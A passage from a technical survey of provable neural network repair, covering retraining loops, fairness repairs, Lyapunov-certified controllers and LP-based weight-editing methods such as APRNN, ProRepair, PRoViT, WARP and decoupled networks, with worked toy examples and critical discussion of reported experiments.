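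The verifier often found counterexamples after the falsifier had stopped finding any, so the loop needed several more rounds. Ideally, the verifier would have run only once, at the end, and returned a proof. The falsifier found many of the counterexamples, but the network also had to be corrected on those the verifier found before a proof was possible.

### When no retraining can succeed

A repair loop can also fail because no choice of weights satisfies the property. Boetius and colleagues could measure this for linear regression models because a quadratic programming solver can find the best weights directly, without a loop. Only the corners matter for these models, so the infinitely many constraints reduce to a short list.

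They tested this on models that act as a database index. Each model predicts the position of a number in a sorted list of 190,000 integers, and the property limits how far the prediction can be from the true position. They compared the solver with SpecRepair and with Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the training set and refits the model, much like the original version of the loop.

| Method | Success, error at most 100 | Success, error at most 150 |
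|---|---|---|
| Adding counterexamples to the training set (Ouroboros) | 30% | 77% |
| Penalized loss (SpecRepair) | 58% | 94% |
| Direct solution | 72% | 97% |

These rates include models that satisfied the property from the start. The direct method finds a repair whenever one exists, so about 28% of the models could not be repaired under the stricter limit. An engineer using only the loop could not tell such a case from slow progress. These cases call for a larger model or a weaker property.

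SpecRepair's penalized loss beat Ouroboros's plain retraining, even though SpecRepair had at most two rounds and Ouroboros had five. This supports using the penalty, but the models were tiny, and the researchers had to reimplement Ouroboros because its original code wasn't public.

### Fairness repairs

Some recent work applies the loop to individual fairness, which requires a network to make the same decision about two people who differ only in protected attributes such as race, sex or age. A counterexample is then a pair of inputs, such as two loan applicants with the same job and income who receive different decisions because one is a man and the other is a woman.

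Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks*, present a tool called FaVeR. It doesn't resume ordinary training. Instead, it uses the counterexample to decide which weights to change:

1. A verifier searches for an unfair pair. If none exists, the repair is finished.
2. FaVeR runs both inputs through the network and gives each unit a score equal to the difference between its two values.
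3. It selects the units whose score is at least halfway between the lowest and highest scores.
4. Starting from the output layer and working backwards, it lowers the weights that feed each selected unit. The reduction is larger for larger weights and higher scores.
5. It keeps a change only if the loss in accuracy stays within a set tolerance, and it changes each unit at most once.

Under the last rule, FaVeR can't make more changes than there are units, so it is guaranteed to stop. The question of termination that Boetius and colleagues left open is therefore easy to answer here, but only because FaVeR can stop without making the network fair.

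Fayyazi and colleagues tested FaVeR on 26 networks with 10 to 900 units, trained on four data sets about credit, income, bank marketing and criminal justice. In these tests, unprotected attributes could differ by up to 0.01. Three networks were already fair. The researchers report that FaVeR repaired the other 23 and that the verifier confirmed each result. The largest loss of accuracy was 2.29 percentage points, and repairs took from under a second to 140 seconds.

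Some of these repairs may have produced networks that give the same answer for every input, which would make them perfectly fair by this definition. All five credit networks ended with an accuracy of exactly 69.33%, although four had started between 70.67% and 71.37%. An older provable method used for comparison also reached exactly 69.33%. Networks that give every applicant the same answer would match in this way, because their accuracy depends only on how common that answer is in the data. Four of the five bank-marketing networks similarly ended at 86.88%. The results don't include the share of each answer that the repaired networks give, which would confirm or rule out this explanation.

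*FETA* (2022) describes a way to guarantee fairness without changing the network. For each person, it uses verification counterexamples to find the majority decision across everyone who shares that person's non-protected attributes, then returns that decision. Instead of repairing one pair at a time, *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) computes bounds on the network's outputs over the whole set of inputs similar to a biased one.

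### Controllers with a stability certificate

Control engineers can use the loop to train a controller together with a Lyapunov function, which provides evidence that the controller works. The function gives every state of the system a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If the number falls at every step, the system approaches the target. Both the controller and the Lyapunov function can be neural networks. The verifier checks whether the number falls from every state in some region, and a counterexample is a state from which it doesn't.

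Such a counterexample can point to a fault in either the controller or the Lyapunov function. Suppose a vehicle should stop at position 0 and the Lyapunov function is its distance from there. The controller moves the vehicle from 2 to −2.5, so the distance rises from 2 to 2.5 when it should fall, and position 2 is a counterexample. But if the next step takes the vehicle from −2.5 to 0, the controller has still brought it to the right place, and the Lyapunov function needs to change. Retraining can adjust both networks at once, so an engineer doesn't have to decide in advance which one is wrong.

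A Lyapunov function that still has counterexamples doesn't certify stability over the region, so each counterexample is useful only as a step towards the proof. An ordinary classifier, by contrast, may improve after a few rounds of retraining even if the verifier never finishes.

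## Editing the existing weights

Retraining changes every weight a little, and the network must then be checked to see whether the property holds. An engineer can instead treat the new weights as unknowns, write the required behaviour as constraints on them, and have a solver find the smallest change that meets the constraints. The repaired network keeps its layers and size, so the same software can run it and the same verifiers can check it.

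### Solving for the output weights

A network small enough to repair by hand has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1), for x between 0 and 2

As x goes from 0 to 1, only the first unit is on, and the output falls from 0 to −1. From 1 to 2, both units are on, their slopes cancel, and the output stays at −1. The two linear regions meet at x = 1.

Suppose f(0.5) must lie between −1 and −0.8, and f(1.5) between −0.2 and 0. The network outputs −0.5 and −1, so both inputs are counterexamples.

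The output layer is the easiest place to fix them. Call its two weights a and b, which start at −1 and 1. At x = 0.5 the hidden units produce 0.5 and 0, and at x = 1.5 they produce 1.5 and 0.5. Changing a and b doesn't affect these four numbers, so the requirements are linear:

−1 ≤ 0.5a ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ 1.5a + 0.5b ≤ 0

Minimizing |a + 1| + |b − 1| under these constraints is a linear program (LP). The first line requires a to be at most −1.6, and the second then requires b to be at least 4.4. The smallest repair is therefore a = −1.6 and b = 4.4.

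The repair also raises the output at x = 2 from −1 to 1.2. The original network never gave a positive output in this range, but the repaired one does for every x above about 1.57. No other repair that changes only a and b gives a lower output at x = 2. The output at x = 1 is a, which is now at most −1.6, and the output at x = 1.5 must be at least −0.2, so the output rises by at least 1.4 between them. Because the network is affine between 1 and 2, the output rises by the same amount again from x = 1.5 to x = 2, where it must be at least 1.2.

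Adding a bias c to the output helps somewhat. The LP solution becomes a = 0.1, b = 1 and c = −0.85, which lowers the total change from 4 to 1.95. The output at x = 2 is only 0.35, but the output at x = 0 moves from 0 to −0.85.

Both solutions also put f(0.5) at exactly −0.8 and f(1.5) at exactly −0.2, because the smallest change meets the constraints with no room to spare. An engineer therefore needs to add a small margin to guard against rounding errors.

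### Why hidden weights are harder to change

The side effect was unavoidable because an output-layer edit can't move the border at x = 1. Editing the hidden layer does move the border, even when the engineer wants to keep it fixed.

Suppose the second unit computes ReLU(w·x − 1), with w starting at 1. It is on when x is above its border, 1/w. Raising w to 2 doubles the unit's slope and also moves the border from 1 to 0.5. This coupling between a unit's value and its border is the main obstacle to repairing hidden layers.

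The same two counterexamples show the problem. Changing the first unit to ReLU(1.6x) brings f(0.5) to −0.8, as required. At x = 1.5 this unit contributes −2.4, so the second unit must contribute at least 2.2, which requires a weight w of about 2.13. But the second unit then turns on at about x = 0.47, so it adds about 0.07 at x = 0.5. The output there becomes −0.73, and the first requirement fails again. Raising the first weight further also raises the w needed to meet the second requirement, and no pair of hidden weights satisfies both requirements. A first-layer repair is possible only if the biases can change too.

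The solver must determine whether each unit is on or off for each listed input. Two units and two inputs give at most 16 combinations, so the solver could try a separate LP for each, but 300 units and 100 inputs give up to 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Changing weights in two layers at once adds a second difficulty, because the unknowns multiply each other. For example, a network without ReLUs that computes a·w·x and must output 1 at x = 1 can use a = 2 and w = 0.5, or a = 0.5 and w = 2. Averaging these two solutions gives a = w = 1.25, and the network then outputs about 1.56. In an LP, the average of two solutions is always a solution, so no LP can describe this set of repairs.

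### Using a verifier to find the weights

Minimal modification, the 2020 method of Goldberger and colleagues, avoids the products by changing one layer at a time. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the values entering the edited layer are constant for each listed input. A verifier then treats the weight changes as unknowns and checks whether changing each weight by at most δ can produce allowed outputs on all the listed inputs.

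The answers have the opposite meaning from ordinary verification. "Satisfiable" means that a repair exists, and the example that the verifier returns is a set of repaired weights. "Unsatisfiable" proves that no change within δ can work. Repeating the query with different values of δ narrows down the size of the smallest repair. For the toy network, if only the two hidden weights may change, the answer is "unsatisfiable" for every δ.

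The guarantee covers only the listed inputs, and the verifier has to work through the either/or choices that make hidden layers hard to edit. This method repaired none of the ACAS Xu cases in the comparison with SpecRepair.

### How hard repair is in general

The known complexity bounds depend on which weights may change and whether the repair covers points or regions:

| Question for a ReLU network | Known bound |
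|---|---|
| Does the network satisfy a property? | co-NP-complete |
| Repair listed inputs by changing the last layer | Polynomial time, with an LP |
| Repair listed inputs by changing one hidden layer | NP-hard |
| Repair a region, with new weights from a finite grid | In Σ₂ᵖ |
| Repair a region, with any real numbers as new weights | In ∃∀ℝ |

The NP-hardness result comes from Goldberger and colleagues, as Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023) note in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. The last two rows are from a preprint by Wurm (2026), *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

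Region repair looks for weights that give an allowed output for every input in a set. If the weights are restricted to a finite grid, they are short enough to write down, and the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because a computer could solve it by guessing the weights correctly and then running one complete verification. If the weights can be any real numbers, the constraints contain products of unknowns, and the problem falls into ∃∀ℝ, a class defined by polynomial constraints over the real numbers.

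Both bounds are upper limits. Wurm conjectures, but doesn't prove, that region repair is among the hardest problems in each class, so region repair could still be no harder than verification.

He does prove a related result that identifies multiplication as a cause of difficulty. The usual verification questions are easy for networks without ReLUs. But if the weights of such a network are known only to lie within narrow ranges, deciding whether some choice of weights produces a given kind of output is as hard as solving systems of polynomial equations over the real numbers. His proof fixes the input to a single value, so the hard cases amount to repairing one input with several layers free to change. These cases do require the network to use some weights in two places, as convolutional layers do.

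Wurm also points out that rounding changes the problem. A tool that searches over real numbers and then rounds the result to the deployed number format has solved only the real-number problem, so the rounded network needs its own check.

### Keeping every unit's state fixed

Tao and colleagues' tool, APRNN, turns hidden-layer repair into an LP by deciding the either/or choices in advance. It guarantees repairs on whole regions, each consisting of a list of corners and everything between them.

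Checking only the corners of a region isn't enough. Suppose the repaired toy network, with output weights −1.6 and 4.4, must have an output of at least −1.3 for all x from 0.8 to 1.6. The outputs at the two ends are −1.28 and 0.08, which are both allowed. But the output bends at the border x = 1, inside the region, and its value there is −1.6, which is below the limit.

If every unit kept the same state over the whole region, the network would be affine there, and allowed outputs at the corners would guarantee allowed outputs everywhere between them. This works because APRNN's properties are linear conditions on the output. The tool therefore moves the borders out of the region:

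1. Pick a reference point for the region, run the network on it, and record which units are on.
2. Choose one layer whose weights may change, and let the biases of that layer and all later layers change too.
3. For each corner, write every unit's input as a linear expression in the unknowns, and require the unit to have its recorded state.
4. Require the output at each corner to be allowed.
5. Solve the LP, minimizing the changes to the parameters and to the outputs at the corners.

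In the toy network, the second unit is on at a reference point of x = 1.2. Requiring it to be on at x = 0.8 as well gives 0.8w − 1 ≥ 0, so w rises from 1 to 1.25 and the border moves to the edge of the region. APRNN can then repair the two ends by changing the output layer.

Later biases can change without creating products of unknowns because they are only added, whereas later weights would multiply values that already depend on the unknowns. Tao and colleagues found that freeing these extra biases improves repairs in practice. To change several layers, APRNN solves several LPs in turn. The early LPs only make the network affine over the region, and the last one enforces the property.

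APRNN also works for some activation functions other than ReLU. Hardswish, for example, is curved for inputs between −3 and 3 and linear outside that range, so APRNN requires each unit's input to stay at most −3 or at least 3.

If APRNN returns a network, that network satisfies the property at every point of every listed region. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the network and the number of corners. APRNN may fail to find a repair that exists, because it considers only one pattern of states per region. Suppose the toy network must give a higher output at 1.5 than at both 1.2 and 1.8. All three inputs lie in one linear region, and no affine function can do this. The engineer has to choose reference points with different states so that the LP moves a border between them.

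The largest network that APRNN repaired on a list of individual images was VGG19, an image classifier with 143.7 million parameters. Its main result for whole input regions is on ACAS Xu network N2,9, where it took 102 seconds to enforce all five applicable properties over their entire input sets. One of these is property 8, on which SpecRepair and the tools compared with it had failed. Tao and colleagues report only the running time and the guarantee for this result, so it doesn't show how closely the repaired network agrees with the original.

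The input sets were divided into 27,600 small pieces with six corners each. Neighbouring pieces share corners, and a unit can't be both on and off at the same corner, so each unit must have the same state on neighbouring pieces unless its input is exactly zero at the corners they share. The repaired network therefore has little room to bend inside a connected region, and is probably simpler there than the original.

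The number of corners also limits the method, since a 16-dimensional box has 65,536. Ma, Wang and colleagues report in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects* (2025) that the LP for a single 16-dimensional region had more than a billion coefficients and needed over 10,000 seconds and 200 GB of memory.

### Using bounds instead of fixed states

A relaxation-based verifier computes bounds that hold whether a unit is active or inactive, so it doesn't have to determine every unit's state. In 2024, Tao and Thakur applied this idea to repair with a method based on parametric linear relaxation, in which the bounds are formulas in the new weights instead of numbers.

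Suppose the toy network, with hidden weights v and w, must output at most −0.8 for all x from 0.5 to 0.6. The first unit produces at least 0.5v. The second produces at most t, where t is any number that is at least 0 and at least 0.6w − 1. The output is therefore at most t − 0.5v, so it is enough to require t − 0.5v ≤ −0.8. This requirement and the bounds on t are linear in v, w and t, so a linear program can find the weights without separate cases for the second unit being on or off. With w left at 1, t can be 0 and v has to rise to 1.6.

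The guarantee still covers the whole region, because any weights that satisfy the LP keep the bound, and therefore the true output, within the limit. But the bound is usually loose, so the LP may change the weights more than necessary or have no solution even when a valid repair exists.

**ProRepair**, a method by Ma and colleagues, changes the early layers and leaves the last few alone. They avoid the last layers because these turn the network's internal features into a decision, and a large change there affects every input. In one test on an image classifier with a hidden backdoor, repairing the later layers with APRNN lowered accuracy by nearly 40%, while ProRepair lowered it by 1.5%.

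To repair a point, ProRepair first computes the preimage, which is the set of features that the unchanged last layers map to an allowed output. In the toy network, the output is the second unit's value minus the first's. For f(0.5) to lie between −1 and −0.8, the first value must exceed the second by 0.8 to 1. At x = 0.5 the values are 0.5 and 0, a difference of only 0.5, so they are outside the preimage.

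Computing the whole preimage of a large network is impractical, so ProRepair looks for a small box inside it. It starts with a box around the current features and uses bounds to check whether every point in the box gives an allowed output. If not, it moves the centre of the box to the point that looks best according to the bounds and checks again. In the toy case, it might arrive at a box centred on 0.9 and 0 that extends 0.05 in each direction.

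Ordinary gradient training then adjusts the early layers until they map x = 0.5 into the box. It minimizes the distance to the box's centre rather than its edge, because the gradient of the distance to the edge would shrink as the features got closer, and training could stall just outside.

To repair a region of inputs, ProRepair repeats the point repair. It uses bounds on the whole network to guess the worst input in the region, then runs the network on that input. If the input is a real counterexample, ProRepair includes it in the next point repair. It cuts any region that the bounds still can't prove in half along one input dimension, chosen for its wide range and strong influence on the output. It stops when the bounds prove every piece, or when there are more than 10,000 pieces.

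ProRepair is therefore closer to the retraining loop than to APRNN, because its guarantee for a region comes entirely from the final verification. It relies on auto_LiRPA, the library that once had the average-pooling bug. The size of network it can repair also depends on the bounds, and Ma and colleagues put the limit of such verifiers at around 100,000 units.

The ProRepair paper reports that the method repaired all 36 safety violations tested, compared with 8 for the best earlier method, and handled regions with 18 times as many dimensions. When repairing a list of individual points, it was 5 to 2,000 times faster than earlier provable methods.

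**PROF**, the fairness method in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, combines both approaches. It repairs networks that give yes-or-no decisions, where a positive score means yes. For each person in a list, it enforces individual fairness across everyone who differs from that person only in protected attributes or, optionally, slightly in other attributes as well.

PROF first trains the early layers to shrink the range of features that a set of similar people can produce. This reduces bias but doesn't guarantee fairness, so PROF then solves for new weights in the last layer. The network can give either answer as long as everyone in the set gets the same one. A linear program can't express that choice, so PROF uses a mixed-integer program.

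Loose bounds can make this step correct for combinations of hidden-unit values that never occur. In a small example from the paper, bounds that treat the hidden units separately put the network's lowest possible score at −1.8, while the true minimum is −0.6. PROF avoids such corrections by keeping the bounds as formulas in terms of the inputs.

The guarantee covers only people similar to those on the list. Outside the guarantee, measured fairness improved by 95.93% on full data sets and 93.16% on the whole input space, compared with 71.44% and 72.67% for the best alternative. The first two figures are averages according to the paper's introduction but maximums according to its abstract. As with FaVeR, the fairness figures mean little without the corresponding accuracy.

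### Transformers

Transformers violate the assumptions behind most of these methods because their attention layers multiply together values that all depend on the input. The last layer is still a weighted sum, so the LP from the toy example applies to it directly.

Nawas, Tao and Thakur, in *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers*, use the LP to repair image classifiers, but had to reduce its size first. The last layer of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, takes in 768 numbers and produces a score for each of 1,000 classes, so the full LP has 769,000 unknown weights and biases. Each listed image adds 999 constraints, one for each wrong class that the right class has to beat. With 700 images, the full LP has roughly a billion coefficients, and the solver ran out of memory with more images.

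The PRoViT method changes only the weights for classes that appear in the list. If the images come from ten classes, the number of unknowns falls to 7,690. The other classes keep their old scores, so the repair succeeds for an image if the right class scores higher than the other edited classes and higher than the top score before the repair. This condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the class that had the top score may be among the edited ones and end up with a lower score.

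PRoViT repaired 2,000 images on ViT-B/16 in 1,423 seconds and lost 0.12% of accuracy on other images. The largest network in the study was ViT-L/32, with about 300 million parameters. Fine-tuning only the last layer raised accuracy on similar images by 54.33%, compared with 36.18% for fine-tuning every layer. PRoViT can therefore start by fine-tuning the last layer and solve the linear program only if some images are still misclassified. None of these methods worked well on ResNet152 and VGG19, two older image classifiers.

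Nawas and colleagues also count fine-tuning alone as provable repair if it continues until the network classifies every listed image correctly. That is reasonable, but "provable" means little for a finite list, which is easy to test. The LP is useful because it finds a small change quickly. Only when the repair covers a region of inputs does a guarantee add something that testing can't.

The last layer of a language classifier may have too few weights to satisfy a long list of repairs. A classifier that labels reviews as positive or negative has only two classes, so if its last layer takes in 768 numbers, that layer has only 1,536 weights. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the layer before the last one, which in this example could have 768 × 768, or about 590,000, weights.

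An activation function follows that layer, so the constraints are no longer linear. WARP approximates the function linearly, using its slope at the current weights, and solves a quadratic program that minimizes a squared measure of the change in weights. The linear constraints require each listed input to get the right class by a set margin and each input on a second list to keep its current class. Because of the approximation, WARP repeats the process from the new weights until the margins hold, and the researchers confirm the result on the real network.

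The researchers tested WARP on two transformers, using sentences altered to fool classifiers. WARP corrected every sentence it was given to fix and kept every answer it was given to preserve. On other altered sentences, it was up to 18.8 percentage points more accurate than methods based on gradient training. The researchers also report that PRoViT's combination of fine-tuning and solving doesn't carry over to language models, because the solving step destroys what the model learned from fine-tuning.

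WARP needs its own fine-tuning first when changes to the chosen layer have too little effect on the decision. Hsu and colleagues chose the test sentences after this step, and the second list includes only sentences that the fine-tuned model got right. The perfect score on that list therefore doesn't show whether the fine-tuning itself changed any answers.

WARP also provides a robustness guarantee for each repaired sentence. If the right class wins by a margin of 1 and the last two layers can amplify a change at most tenfold, the answer stays the same for any change of up to 0.05 in the numbers entering the repaired layer. Replacing one word with a synonym can change those numbers by far more, so the guarantee doesn't show that the classifier withstands rewording.

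## Decoupled layers

APRNN gets around the coupling between a unit's value and its border by holding every unit's state fixed. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* instead separates the two by using two copies of the network. The activation copy determines which units are on, and the value copy computes the output. Editing only the value copy can't move a border, so an LP can repair any single layer.

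*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) introduced the idea under the name "masking network". That version changed one weight at a time, each time choosing the change that satisfied the most constraints. On one ACAS Xu network, it removed stray patches of strong-turn advisories from areas of weak turns and raised the share of constraints met from 99.6% to 99.994%. Because some constraints were still unmet, the repair came with no guarantee. The 2021 method changes a whole layer at once and either meets every constraint or proves that no change to that layer can.

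### How the two copies work together

For each input, a decoupled ReLU network works in three steps:

1. Run the activation copy as an ordinary network and record which units are on.
2. Run the value copy on the same input. Each unit passes on its weighted sum if the matching unit in the activation copy is on, and outputs zero otherwise.
3. Return the value copy's output.

Unlike a ReLU, a unit in the value copy can output a negative number, because the sign of its own sum doesn't determine whether it is active. Before the repair, both copies have the same weights, and together they compute the same function as the original network.

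Running two copies of the network can double the computation, but in practice it often adds less because the layers before the edited one are identical in both copies and need to run only once. If the edited layer is the last one and no activation function follows it, decoupling is unnecessary, and the result is an ordinary network with new output weights.

### The repair as a linear program

The small network from the previous section computes f(x) = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1). Its output must lie between −1 and −0.8 at x = 0.5, and between −0.2 and 0 at x = 1.5. No choice of the two hidden weights in the ordinary network could meet both requirements.

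In the decoupled version, let p be the change to the first unit's weight, q the change to the second unit's weight and r the change to the second unit's bias. At x = 0.5 the activation copy turns on only the first unit, so the output is −0.5(1 + p). At x = 1.5 both units are on, and the output is −1.5(1 + p) + 1.5(1 + q) − 1 + r. The requirements become:

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5p ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r ≤ 0

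The first line requires p to be at least 0.6, and the second then requires 1.5q + r to be at least 1.7. Increasing q raises this sum more than increasing r by the same amount, so the smallest total change is p = 0.6, q ≈ 1.133 and r = 0. The outputs are then −0.8 and −0.2.

The same edit fails in the ordinary network because it moves the second unit's border, making f(0.5) about −0.733, above the limit of −0.8.

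The same reasoning works for deeper networks. For a fixed input, the activation copy fixes every unit's state, so the value copy is just a series of weighted sums. A change Δ to the weights of one layer therefore changes the output in exact proportion:

N′(x) = N(x) + J·Δ

Here N(x) is the original output and J is the Jacobian, a table of how fast each output changes with each weight in the layer. Machine learning software can compute J automatically. In a decoupled network the formula is exact for changes of any size, as long as only one layer changes, whereas in an ordinary network it is only an approximation for small changes.

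The repair is the solution of this problem:

minimize |Δ| subject to A(N(x) + J·Δ) ≤ b for every listed input x

J is different for each input, and A and b describe the allowed outputs. For a classifier, each row of A requires one wrong class to score no higher than the right one. The size |Δ| can be the sum of the absolute changes or the largest single change, and an LP can handle either with extra variables. If the LP has no solution, no edit to that layer's value weights can produce allowed outputs for all the inputs. Failed gradient training doesn't prove this, since another learning rate might have succeeded.

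The method also works with other activation functions when the repair covers a list of points. Each unit in the value copy then uses the tangent line to the activation function at the matching unit's input. A large repair can therefore produce values that the original network never could. For example, tanh never exceeds 1, but its tangent at −1 does once the input passes about 3.2.

### The jump at the border

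A ReLU network is continuous, but a repaired decoupled network may not be. In the example, the output is −1.6x up to x = 1 and about 0.533x − 1 beyond it, so it jumps by about 1.133 at the border, from −1.6 to about −0.467. The jump occurs because the second unit's value in the edited value copy is about 1.133 when the unit turns on, whereas in the ordinary network it is zero.

A jump could be a problem for a controller, because a tiny change in a sensor reading could cause a large change in the output. Minimizing the largest single change instead of the total makes the jump larger here, at 1.36, with p = 0.6 and q = r = 0.68.

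Adding the constraint q + r = 0 would rule out the jump. The smallest edit is then p = 0.6, q = 3.4 and r = −3.4, which gives −1.6·ReLU(x) + 4.4·ReLU(x − 1). This is the same function as the output-layer repair in the previous section, which raised the output at x = 2 from −1 to 1.2. The repair with the jump raises it only to about 0.067. In this example, decoupling reduces the side effect far from the border but introduces a jump at the border.

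### From points to regions

Edits to the value copy leave every linear region where it was, and the repaired network is still affine within each one. As with APRNN, a set of linear conditions on the output therefore holds throughout a region exactly when it holds at the corners. This reduces infinitely many inputs to a finite list:

1. Find the linear regions that overlap the input set to be repaired, and cut them off at its edge.
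2. List the corners of each piece. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* calls these key points.
3. Require an allowed output at each key point, using the on/off pattern of the piece it belongs to.
4. Solve the LP.

Suppose the small network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5. The border at x = 1 divides this range into two pieces, so the key points are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5. The border appears twice because the output may jump there, and both sides have to be allowed:

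−0.8 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5p ≤ −0.4

−0.8 ≤ −1 − p ≤ −0.4

−0.8 ≤ −1 − p + q + r ≤ −0.4

−0.8 ≤ −1 − 1.5p + 1.5q + r ≤ −0.4

(The paper's version of the third line omits q + r, but the solution is the same.) The first two lines force p to be −0.2, and q and r can stay at zero. The repaired output falls from −0.4 at x = 0.5 to −0.8 at x = 1, then rises to −0.7 at x = 1.5. There is no jump because the second unit hasn't changed.

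The reduction works in both directions, so if the LP has no solution, no edit to that layer's value weights can make the property hold over the whole set. A failed APRNN repair doesn't prove that a repair is impossible. The activation functions must be piecewise linear, because a curved function has a different tangent at every input and so has no linear regions.

### Why the sets have one or two dimensions

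The LP needs a complete list of the linear regions. For a line segment, an algorithm from *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds them one layer at a time, with each layer dividing only the pieces left by earlier layers. Suppose the small network's output feeds another unit that computes ReLU(f(x) + 0.5). The first layer divides the range from 0 to 2 at x = 1. On the piece from 0 to 1, f(x) = −x, so the new unit switches off at x = 0.5. On the piece from 1 to 2, f stays at −1 and the unit is always off. The linear regions are 0 to 0.5, 0.5 to 1 and 1 to 2.

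*SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) extends this to flat two-dimensional sets. The tool stores each piece as a polygon, listing its corners in counter-clockwise order. If a unit is on at some corners and off at others, the tool finds the two points where the line between on and off crosses the polygon's edges, and cuts the polygon between them. On eight two-dimensional slices of an ACAS Xu network, it found 30,769 to 38,965 linear regions per slice, in 10 to 13 seconds each.

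In more than two dimensions, the tool has to track how the faces of each piece fit together. The order of a polygon's corners determines its edges, but a five-dimensional box has 32 corners, 80 edges and 130 faces of higher dimension, and cutting it changes many of them. Sotoudeh and Thakur tried higher-dimensional versions and found this tracking too slow.

The number of regions is also an obstacle. Theory suggests that for a network with m units, it grows roughly like mⁿ on an n-dimensional set. With 300 units, m² is 90,000 and m⁵ is about 2.4 trillion. These are rough scales rather than counts, but they show why a method that handles a two-dimensional slice in seconds can't handle the full five-dimensional input set of an ACAS Xu property. Finitely many slices can't cover that set either, because each has zero five-dimensional volume.

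SyReNN uses floating-point arithmetic, which can misplace corners slightly. Its developers suggest a second pass with exact fractions when precision matters. *PRDNN*, the repair method's PyPI release, needs the Gurobi solver and, for region repair, a running SyReNN server.

### Misclassified photographs

In the first experiment, the researchers repaired SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 18 layers and 727,626 parameters. They kept only nine of its output classes. On those classes, it correctly classified 93.6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They repaired it on up to 752 natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that image classifiers often get wrong. Before repair, the network classified 18.6% of the 752 correctly and misclassified about 612.

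They solved a separate LP for each of ten layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned all the weights with gradient training until the network classified every listed image correctly. Both approaches therefore reached 100% efficacy, and the table compares their drawdown on about 500 validation images.

| Images | LP, best layer | LP, worst layer | Fine-tuning, batches of 2 | Fine-tuning, batches of 16 |
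|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 (1 min 39 s) | 39.0 | 10.2 (4 min 32 s) | 8.2 (9 min 24 s) |
| 200 | 1.1 (2 min 51 s) | 40.8 | 9.6 (12 min 20 s) | 9.6 (26 min 35 s) |
| 400 | 5.1 (4 min 45 s) | 51.4 | 13.8 (34 min 3 s) | 11.1 (1 h 9 min) |
| 752 | 5.3 (8 min 28 s) | 58.8 | 15.4 (1 h 22 min) | 13.4 (2 h 33 min) |

The best drawdown for 752 images was 5.3 points, much better than fine-tuning's 13.4 to 15.4. But the researchers picked the best layer by its drawdown on the same 500 images, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. The choice of layer matters far more than the choice between the LP and fine-tuning, since repairing the worst layer lost 58.8 points. That repair was also the smallest possible for its layer, so a minimal weight change does not guarantee a small loss of accuracy.

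The times for the best layer also exclude the time spent finding it. Repairing all the layers one after another took 4 hours 10 minutes for 752 images, longer than either fine-tuning run. Drawdown was consistently lower for later layers, so an engineer could save time by starting with those. The solver proved that no repair existed for two of the ten layers, and it ran out of time on another.

The experiment has no generalization score, because the photographs have no common fault that a repair could correct elsewhere.

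### Foggy digits

The second experiment applied region repair to a three-layer digit classifier that was 96.5% accurate on the MNIST test set but only about 20% accurate on foggy versions of the digits. Each repair region was a line between a clean image and its foggy version, and the repaired network had to assign every blend of the two the same class as the clean image.

The researchers used 10 to 100 lines. A hundred lines produced 16,024 key points, so each line crossed about 80 linear regions on average. The LP repaired every line completely, whether it edited the second layer or the third. Fine-tuning used the same number of points sampled at random from the lines, so it gave no guarantee for the points between them.

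The table gives drawdown on 10,000 clean test digits, followed by generalization on the foggy versions of the same digits, in percentage points.

| Lines | LP, layer 2 | LP, layer 3 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 / 30.7 | 5.7 / 32.1 | 56.0 / 4.2 | 8.3 / 27.5 |
| 25 | 1.8 / 35.5 | 5.5 / 38.3 | 36.5 / 22.4 | 3.8 / 51.0 |
| 50 | 2.6 / 38.3 | 5.9 / 44.5 | 85.2 / −8.2 (timed out) | 4.7 / 55.8 |
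| 100 | 2.4 / 42.9 | 5.9 / 46.0 | 31.4 / 37.7 | 3.2 / 60.0 |

With a learning rate of 0.05, fine-tuning damaged the network badly, and in one case the network never recovered. With a rate of 0.01, fine-tuning generalized better than the LP from 25 lines upwards. After 100 lines, the fine-tuned network's accuracy on foggy digits was 79.5%, compared with 62.4% for the layer-2 repair and 65.5% for the layer-3 repair. Fine-tuning took 1.6 seconds, while the LP took almost 11 minutes for layer 2 and 18 seconds for layer 3.

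On this evidence, an engineer who mainly wants a classifier that handles fog would do better with fine-tuning, if its hyperparameters are well chosen. The LP is more predictable because it has no learning rate to set, and with only 10 lines it did better than either fine-tuning run. But its guarantee covers only the chosen lines, and the repaired network still misclassified more than a third of other foggy digits.

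Solving the LP took 624 of the 656 seconds spent on layer 2, while finding the linear regions took one second. The researchers didn't repair the first layer because it has more than 78,000 weights, one for each pixel-unit pair, and each weight is an unknown in the LP.

### Ten slices of property 8

The third experiment repaired ACAS Xu network N2,9, which violates property 8. The property covers a five-dimensional input set, so the researchers picked ten random two-dimensional slices that contained violations. This method uses counterexamples to place the slices, but it builds the LP from the slices' linear regions rather than from the counterexamples.

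Property 8 also allows either of two advisories, weak left or clear of conflict, and an LP can't encode an either-or constraint. The researchers therefore strengthened the property by requiring, at each key point, whichever of the two the original network scored better.

This step may leave a gap in the guarantee. Suppose the scores at one corner of a region are 0 for clear of conflict, 10 for weak left and 1 for strong right, and the first two are swapped at another corner. The network chooses the advisory with the lowest score, so both corners meet their requirements. Halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 1, so the network chooses strong right, which property 8 forbids. The guarantee therefore holds for a whole region only if all its corners require the same advisory. The paper describes choosing the required advisory separately for each key point, so regions on the boundary between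 the two advisories may not be fully covered.

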